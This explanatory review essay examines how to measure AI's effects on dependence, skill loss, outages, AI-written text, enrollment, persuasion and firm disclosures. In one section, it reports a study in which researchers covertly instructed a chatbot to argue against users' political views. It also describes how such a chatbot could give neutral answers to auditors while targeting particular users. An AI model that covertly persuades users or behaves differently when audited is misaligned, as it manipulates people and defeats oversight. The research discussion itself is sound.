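*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being and less time with other people. The study ran much longer than the trials, but it measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which changed first. Of the 439 people who answered both times, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. No experimenter imposed this withdrawal, but people who choose to quit probably find it easier than others would.

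Zhao, Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

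The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. This small effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Those who gave up AI also saw more people in person, but their working hours and mood did not differ significantly from the others'. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended.

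This suggests that ordinary use of AI may make people slightly lonelier. It does not suggest that the average participant was emotionally dependent on AI, because dependent people should get worse when they lose it. Some participants could still have been dependent. If 90 of 100 participants became less lonely by 0.2 standard deviations and the other ten became lonelier by 0.8, average loneliness would still fall by 0.10.

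Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent people may not have taken part. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Of the people in the two-week group who stayed to the end, 19% broke the rules or admitted using AI.

The trial also tested whether heavy users responded differently. The effect on loneliness did not detectably vary with how many minutes a day people said they used AI, but people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from stopping. Daily hours would therefore have been a poor way for a company to identify affected users.

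Dropout is a general problem for withdrawal studies. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that learners without access to AI were more likely to leave the study, and interpreted this as a sign that they saw less value in continuing. But in Zhao and colleagues' trial, 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the longer break came with an $80 bonus and the shorter one with less than $6.

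Changing a product can affect users as if it had been taken away, even when no one intended that. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes users' intense feelings of loss after changes to the companion app Replika, and *CoMPASS* (2026) cites evidence of grief in an online community for people with AI partners after companies replaced one model with another. These reports show that the distress exists, but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

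### Skill without the tool

A 2025 study from Poland raised the most concern about lost medical skill. It covered 19 experienced doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before four clinics introduced it and the rest from the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations from before and 22.4% of those from after.

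This design measures the right thing, since the doctors had to work unaided. But the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

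| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice and different patients, so a loss of skill might not have shown in their raw figures. Most of their apparent gain disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, because three doctors with low detection rates did very few in the last phase.

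The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary loss would be less worrying than a permanent one, but it could still affect patients examined during an outage. The margin of error is also wide. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. And since AI hadn't improved their detection, they may never have relied on it much.

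AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better unaided examinations than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in their ability could explain the result.

Experiments outside medicine can use many more people, though usually for much less time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had 354 people solve fraction problems and let some of the people use GPT-5. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The AI group also skipped almost twice as many.

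As in the navigator example, the right comparison is with people who never had AI, but the first experiment had a flaw in how it excluded people. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, and people with AI could pass that test by copying. As a result, they excluded 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

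The smaller gap is the better estimate. It may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability, since the other group had just worked through 11 problems on their own. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference in strategy may not have caused the difference in scores.

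*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite effect in 211 undergraduates, who attended two sessions about a week apart. Students with access to AI learned more, and a smaller gain remained after they lost access. They used it most often to explain concepts, which may be why their results differed from those of people who asked GPT-5 to solve fraction problems.

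The large tutoring studies of 2026 also produced conflicting results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, which covered 30 instructors at an American university, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The students, subjects and amount of supervision differed, so the two results can't be averaged into one small effect. Both studies also looked at learning with a tutor available, which doesn't show whether students became dependent, since a student can learn little without becoming dependent, and one with excellent grades may struggle when the tutor is gone. To measure dependence, researchers would need to remove the tutor and compare these students with similar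 ones who never had it.

### Outages and bans

Outages take AI away from many people at once, without anyone having to volunteer, so researchers can compare activity during an outage with activity at other times. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) identified 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours and compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Matching the time of day removes the effect of daily routines, such as heavy trading near the close.

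A study described by Singapore Management University found that share trading fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. That is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT for their work, but it doesn't show dependence. If trading had risen from 100 to 120 after ChatGPT's release, a 10% fall during an outage would bring it to 108. Investors would have lost part of a benefit but would still be trading more than they did before ChatGPT.

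A longer record can show whether people abandon work during an outage or postpone it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 AI outages and matched them with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs was about a third below normal. It was similarly low two days later and rebounded the day after that. Programs already running kept trading as usual. The traders seem to have relied on AI to write software but not to run it, which a count of their AI use would not have shown.

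Wu also cites an earlier study that found the reverse of dependence. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during its outages, presumably because they had learned from it.

Bans last longer than most outages. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant overall change in Italian software developers' output over the short period it studied. Less experienced developers produced more and better work, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2025) suggests may be a sign that ChatGPT had been holding them back. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few people can have lost much skill or reorganised their work around it, and the same ban today could have very different effects.

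A short ChatGPT outage may also fail to test dependence on AI in general, since users can switch to a competitor. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up all such services for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off tasks, found web searches laborious and accepted lower standards in their writing. One student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

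People can depend on AI in a way that a skills test would miss. Someone who writes as well as ever may still be unable to meet a deadline set on the assumption that they use AI. In ten diaries, participants felt that everyone around them now worked at the speed of AI, and one said his professor had told him to get his paperwork done with it. Oh and colleagues therefore describe AI as part of the infrastructure of work. The sample is too small to show how common this form of dependence is.

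### The success of long-standing Claude users

The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was three points when comparing people doing the same kind of task, and four after also accounting for the model, type of use and country. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice.

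The gap could also arise without anyone improving. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%. Six months later, 45 of the more successful users remain but only 15 of the others. If each person's success rate stays the same, the average among those who remain is 75%, up from 70% for the original group. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe people who have left. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and comparing people within the same task would not remove that difference.

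Anthropic could compare the first-month success rates of today's long-standing users with those of people who joined at the same time and later left. If the two groups started out equal and the remaining users improved, learning would be a more likely explanation. Anthropic would still have to account for better models, which could raise success rates without any change in the users.

Even proof of learning would be weak evidence about dependence. A translator could become very good at getting translations out of Claude while getting worse at translating on their own. Anthropic found that long-standing users delegate less and work through tasks with Claude more, which sounds healthy, but it only describes what they do when Claude is available.

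### What monitoring would catch late or miss

Companies can detect some emotional dependence from what people write. OpenAI has tried to, estimating that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. But companies would miss a user who never mentions the friends they have stopped seeing, and published analyses that don't link a person's conversations to each other would miss a slow change. Researchers could ask users directly, though people who always have a chatbot available may not know how they would feel without it. Protests after a company retires a model are clearer evidence, but they come after the dependence has formed.

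Loss of skill can stay hidden as long as the AI works. Suppose a hospital's doctors find growths in 30% of patients before they have AI and in 35% with it. Two years later, they use AI for nine patients in ten, and find growths in only 24% of patients when working without it. The hospital's published overall rate is then 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 24%, or about 34%, which is four points higher than before AI even though the doctors have become worse at finding growths on their own.

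The hospital could check by having doctors work without AI on randomly chosen days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, it would need about 820 unaided examinations before introducing AI and another 820 after. At 20 a month, the second set would take almost three and a half years. Several hospitals could find out sooner by pooling their results. But if AI improves detection, each unaided examination is more likely to miss something that could harm the patient.

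Skills that people never acquire are even harder to monitor, because a trainee who has always used AI has no earlier score. Researchers would need to compare them with similar trainees who learned without it, and those are becoming scarce. Labour statistics won't help much, since they record that a hospital employs 20 radiologists but not whether any of them can read a scan without AI.

Withdrawal trials would probably underestimate an institution's dependence on AI, which may become visible only when its systems fail. These trials usually take AI away from one person at a time, and that person can ask a colleague who still has it or leave the work until next week. If every doctor in a region loses the same system on the same morning, they can't turn to each other for access or put off the patients who are already waiting.

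## Effects on people who do not use AI

The patients in that waiting room would suffer from the region's dependence on AI even if they had never opened a chatbot. A *spillover* is an effect of AI use on people other than the user. Usage records can miss spillovers completely, because the person affected may have no account.

Suppose a recruiter interviews ten of the 100 people who apply for a job. Chatbots then make applications so easy to write that 300 people apply, but the recruiter still interviews only ten. Someone who writes their own letter now has a 3.3% chance of an interview instead of 10%. The chatbot company's records contain many successful conversations about cover letters, but they don't include this person, who never used the chatbot.

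Spillovers also distort comparisons between users and non-users. In the example of the chatbot that reduces each user's conversation with other people by three minutes a day, somebody else loses those three minutes too. If that person is always a non-user and the two groups are the same size, non-users also lose three minutes a day on average. A researcher comparing the groups would find no difference, even though both groups were talking less.

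### The shared stock of text

People who do not use AI still read text that others wrote with it. Researchers could run a detector on each document to find this text, but detectors are unreliable on edited text and biased against non-native writers of English, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes. Two other methods estimate the AI-assisted share of a collection without classifying individual documents.

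The excess-vocabulary method identifies words that have become more common than earlier trends would predict. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak applied it to 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025 in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). They used 379 words whose use rose sharply after chatbots arrived, such as "delves" and "potential", and extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many papers would have contained it without AI.

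By that estimate, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025. It appeared in 50%, so authors must have used AI on at least 17% of abstracts. The true minimum is higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let q be the observed share, h the expected share without AI, a the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, and β the share of abstracts that are AI-assisted. Then

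q = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (q − h) / (a − h).

Nobody can observe a, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues then counted the papers that contained at least one of a large set of marker words. Nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain one, so a is close to 1 and the minimum becomes an estimate. For December 2025, they estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers were AI-assisted. A paper counts if its authors used AI on any part of it, so 89% is not the share of text that AI wrote. Among 255-word passages, they estimated that 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections were AI-assisted.

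The main source of error is the assumption about what people would have written without AI. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries, 95% of 2025 papers contained a marker word and the estimated AI-assisted share was 68%, which implies that about 84% would have contained one without AI. If scientists had picked up these words by reading each other's AI-assisted papers, and the true share without AI was 90%, the estimate would drop to 50%. Some scientists also avoid words like "delves" because readers associate them with AI, which lowers the estimate. The method was accurate to within two percentage points on simulated data, but the simulation kept human vocabulary fixed, so it did not test this problem.

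Mixture methods use samples of human and AI-generated text to estimate how much of a collection is AI-generated. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) describes a version that works sentence by sentence. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI-generated sentences and 2% of the sentences in a collection, about a quarter of the collection's sentences are AI-generated. With many words, researchers choose the share that makes the observed text most likely.

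The estimate depends on how the researchers produced their sample of AI text. If another prompt led the model to use the word in only 3% of sentences, the estimate would double from a quarter to a half. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%. *Beyond Via* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by including several models and prompts in one calculation, but writers may use models or prompts that the researchers didn't think of.

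In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million web pages captured between 2019 and August 2026, then corrected the totals for the detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022 helped with the correction because hardly any contained AI text, so almost every flag on them was a false alarm. They estimate that 24% of all web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from fewer than 5 a year over the previous two years.

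AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, those with links from many other well-connected sites, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central ones. People presumably spend more time on a national newspaper's site than on a roofing contractor's, so the average reader probably sees AI text on fewer than 24% of pages. Someone who did 90% of their reading on the most central sites and the rest on the least central would see it on about 13% of pages.

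### Whether language is becoming more uniform

In the biomedical papers, use of the marker words has converged across countries. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. This is weak evidence that writing is converging more generally, because these are words that AI overuses and both groups are now close to 100%.

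*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and mostly found no trend toward more uniform writing. Vocabulary became 19% more varied on one standard measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. Papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those of the preceding decade, but that period began almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

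Individual papers can become more varied while different authors' writing becomes more alike. Suppose two writers each use 100 words, with none in common. If a chatbot leads both to use the same 150 words, each writer's vocabulary grows by half, but their combined vocabulary shrinks from 200 words to 150. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) measures diversity by the average difference between pairs of authors, which would detect this change.

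Technology was already making writing more uniform before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from their academic English. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the three periods studied, but most of the fall came around 2016, when neural machine translation spread. The further fall after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant. A researcher who compared only the first and last periods might have attributed the whole decline to chatbots.

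Some words that AI systems use often have also become more common in speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. The study attributed the rise to ChatGPT using a synthetic control, a weighted blend of comparison series that estimates how common the words would have been without it.

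*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked for AI-associated language in unscripted podcasts, because a speaker who reads out a script written by ChatGPT hasn't changed how they talk. It found traces there too. Some of this could be spillover, in which people who never use chatbots pick up words like "delve" from colleagues who do, but the recordings don't show which speakers use chatbots. A few words are also poor evidence that speech as a whole is becoming more uniform.

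### Students who avoid computing

People can also change their plans because of what they expect AI to do. In autumn 2026, US enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

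Students' choices may have changed more than these figures suggest, because most students enrolled in any year started in an earlier one. Suppose a department has 100 students in each of four years, and nobody drops out or switches subject. For its total to fall by 12% in one year, the next intake would have to be 52 instead of 100. In practice, some existing students probably switched too, and separate figures for new and continuing students would show how many.

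AI could have reduced computer-science enrolment by taking over the work of junior programmers, or by leading students to expect that it soon will. Programmers' job prospects could also have worsened for unrelated reasons, such as high interest rates. The economist Jacob Light, who found an earlier fall in enrolment using data from 1,019 colleges, also lists weaker preparation in maths, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science as possible causes. According to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*, his data cannot separate these causes.

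Some students interested in computing may now be studying it without majoring in it. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that students from other departments are crowding into AI courses, including a psychology student with a minor in AI, who would not count as a computing major. Limits on federal loans for graduate students, mentioned in The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026), may have contributed to the 10.4% fall in graduate computing enrollment, but they would not explain the undergraduate figures.

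Surveys suggest that beliefs about AI affect what students choose to study. In October 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,801 students from an opt-in panel, and 16% said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. Among those studying technology, 70% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). But the 16% could include people who moved into computing. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 11% of 80 high school students said generative AI had positively influenced their decision about studying computing, and 10% said its influence had been negative.

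Researchers could measure the effect of beliefs about job prospects by giving a randomly chosen half of school leavers accurate information about the prospects for programmers, then comparing what the two halves choose to study. To test whether a weak job market alone could explain the fall in enrolment, they could look at subjects whose graduates have equally poor prospects but little exposure to AI. If enrolment in those subjects had not fallen, the job market alone would be a less convincing explanation. Neither test would show whether AI had weakened the job market for programmers, which is the attribution problem economists face with payroll data.

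The fall in enrolment will also affect the payroll data from about 2030, when most students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate. If fewer young people then work as programmers, an economist could mistake a shortage of applicants for a shortage of jobs. Pay would help distinguish the two, because a shortage of applicants should push pay up.

### Opinions too small to poll

A chatbot that changed its users' votes would affect everyone living under the government they elected. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this risk in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks to get familiar with it.

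For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero. The 0.034 figure comes from a more sensitive three-question scale, and its interval barely excludes zero, if it does at all.

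After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered a covert argument, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for such arguments. Even then, 40% never encountered one. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though, because people whose earlier chats offered more openings encountered more of the arguments and were no more persuaded.

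The comparison is also somewhat biased against covert persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, when some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose chats had included an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is larger than the overall covert effect but still under a third of the effect of the open conversation.

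A national poll would almost certainly miss a 1-point shift. Detecting a rise in support from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 people in each of two polls, by the usual sample-size formula, and many polls question about 1,000. Detecting a 21-point rise would take about 80 people in each poll. If half the population used the chatbot, the national shift would be half a point, and each poll would need about 157,000 people. Even polls that large would not show what had caused the change.

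The shift might not appear in the national average, because the experimental chatbot argued with both supporters and opponents of basic income and so pushed the two groups in opposite directions. A poll could detect an effect on average opinion only if a chatbot pushed more people one way than the other. A company trying to swing an election would do that, and a shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters who used its chatbot would be a million people.

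Velez and colleagues suggest looking for the persuasion itself. Covert arguments have to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could regularly send it the same questions and check whether the answers had become more political. This would be far cheaper than polling 39,000 people, but a chatbot that targeted particular users might give the auditors neutral answers.

### What people post

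Public posts can reveal problems that surveys don't cover. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier example of a Reddit forum that gave early warning of emotional dependence. The study covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. Software found recurring themes without a preset list, and a language model then labelled the posts.

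The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise around May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model.

Dai and colleagues also designed a monitoring method called PuLSE, which checks every day whether a theme has grown by more than 5% over its earlier average. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, so PuLSE uses a test that limits the overall risk to 10%, however long the monitoring continues. When PuLSE was run on the old posts, its alert about therapy was dated 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o.

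The date of the alert depends partly on hindsight. PuLSE raised no alert when Dai and colleagues used the version of the therapy theme that their software had learned by March 2023. An alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time as the one about therapy, and it is unclear whether anyone would have thought it important. Journalists had also begun to notice AI therapy. Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article on the subject from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert.

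The researchers also grouped the posts with two other methods and found similar themes, so the themes are unlikely to be a quirk of the software. But these checks concern only the posts, and the 10% limit covers only false alarms about changes in what people post. To find out whether the posts reflect how people behave, researchers would need an independent measure of how many people use ChatGPT for emotional support.

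There is good reason to doubt that the number of posts about a use of ChatGPT closely tracks how common that use is. Posts about programming became rarer over the three years, but programmers probably had not stopped using ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues suggest that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings, and programming with ChatGPT had become routine. Posts about therapy could become more common just because people were less embarrassed to admit confiding in a chatbot.

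Changes in who uses the forum can also affect the results. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and about half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT come from people who have not posted there before. Suppose 30 of 1,000 weekly posts are about attachment to AI, and the writers of 20 of them move to a forum for people with AI partners. The share falls from 3% to about 1%, although nobody has become less attached. Researchers could allow for this by monitoring several forums and following the same people across them.

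### What firms disclose

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analysed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. These reports might seem more dependable than Reddit because companies have a legal duty to describe their main risks. Software picked out passages containing AI terms, and a language model classified them.

| Share of annual reports | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
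|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the company's use of AI | 13.8% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Mention AI as a risk | 2.8% | 9.8% | 41.2% |
| Discuss an AI risk in substantive detail | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

Some of these risks are spillovers that can hurt firms with no AI of their own. About 26% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI in connection with cybersecurity, for example because criminals use it for phishing.

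To test the classifier, a person labelled 474 passages from 15 companies. The classifier found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged as about risk were correct. Only 57% of its flags for the use of AI were correct. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the same person settled every disagreement after seeing its answer. The test passages also came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so the test provides little evidence of its accuracy on small firms.

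The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024. The risk itself probably did not triple in a year. Once investors expect a paragraph about AI, a company may add one even if its business hasn't changed. Only about a tenth of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 described a specific mechanism and what the company was doing about it. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may stay vague because details could expose them to lawsuits or alarm investors.

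Disclosure also varies with the rules companies face. In 2025, 58% of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6% on AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter governance requirements. Smaller companies may use less AI, but 30% of AIM reports mentioned using it. A change in the mix of companies sampled could therefore look like a change in risk. If AIM companies went from 40% of a sample to 20%, the share of all reports mentioning AI risk would rise from 37% to 48% even if no company changed what it wrote.

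The classifier tagged passages about actual harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when Jaworski and Sutton read them, only four reports described a real incident. Nobody knows how many incidents the classifier missed, because the passages used to test it described none. Companies also have little reason to disclose incidents. Researchers could estimate how many go unreported by checking whether companies' annual reports mention incidents that courts or regulators have confirmed.
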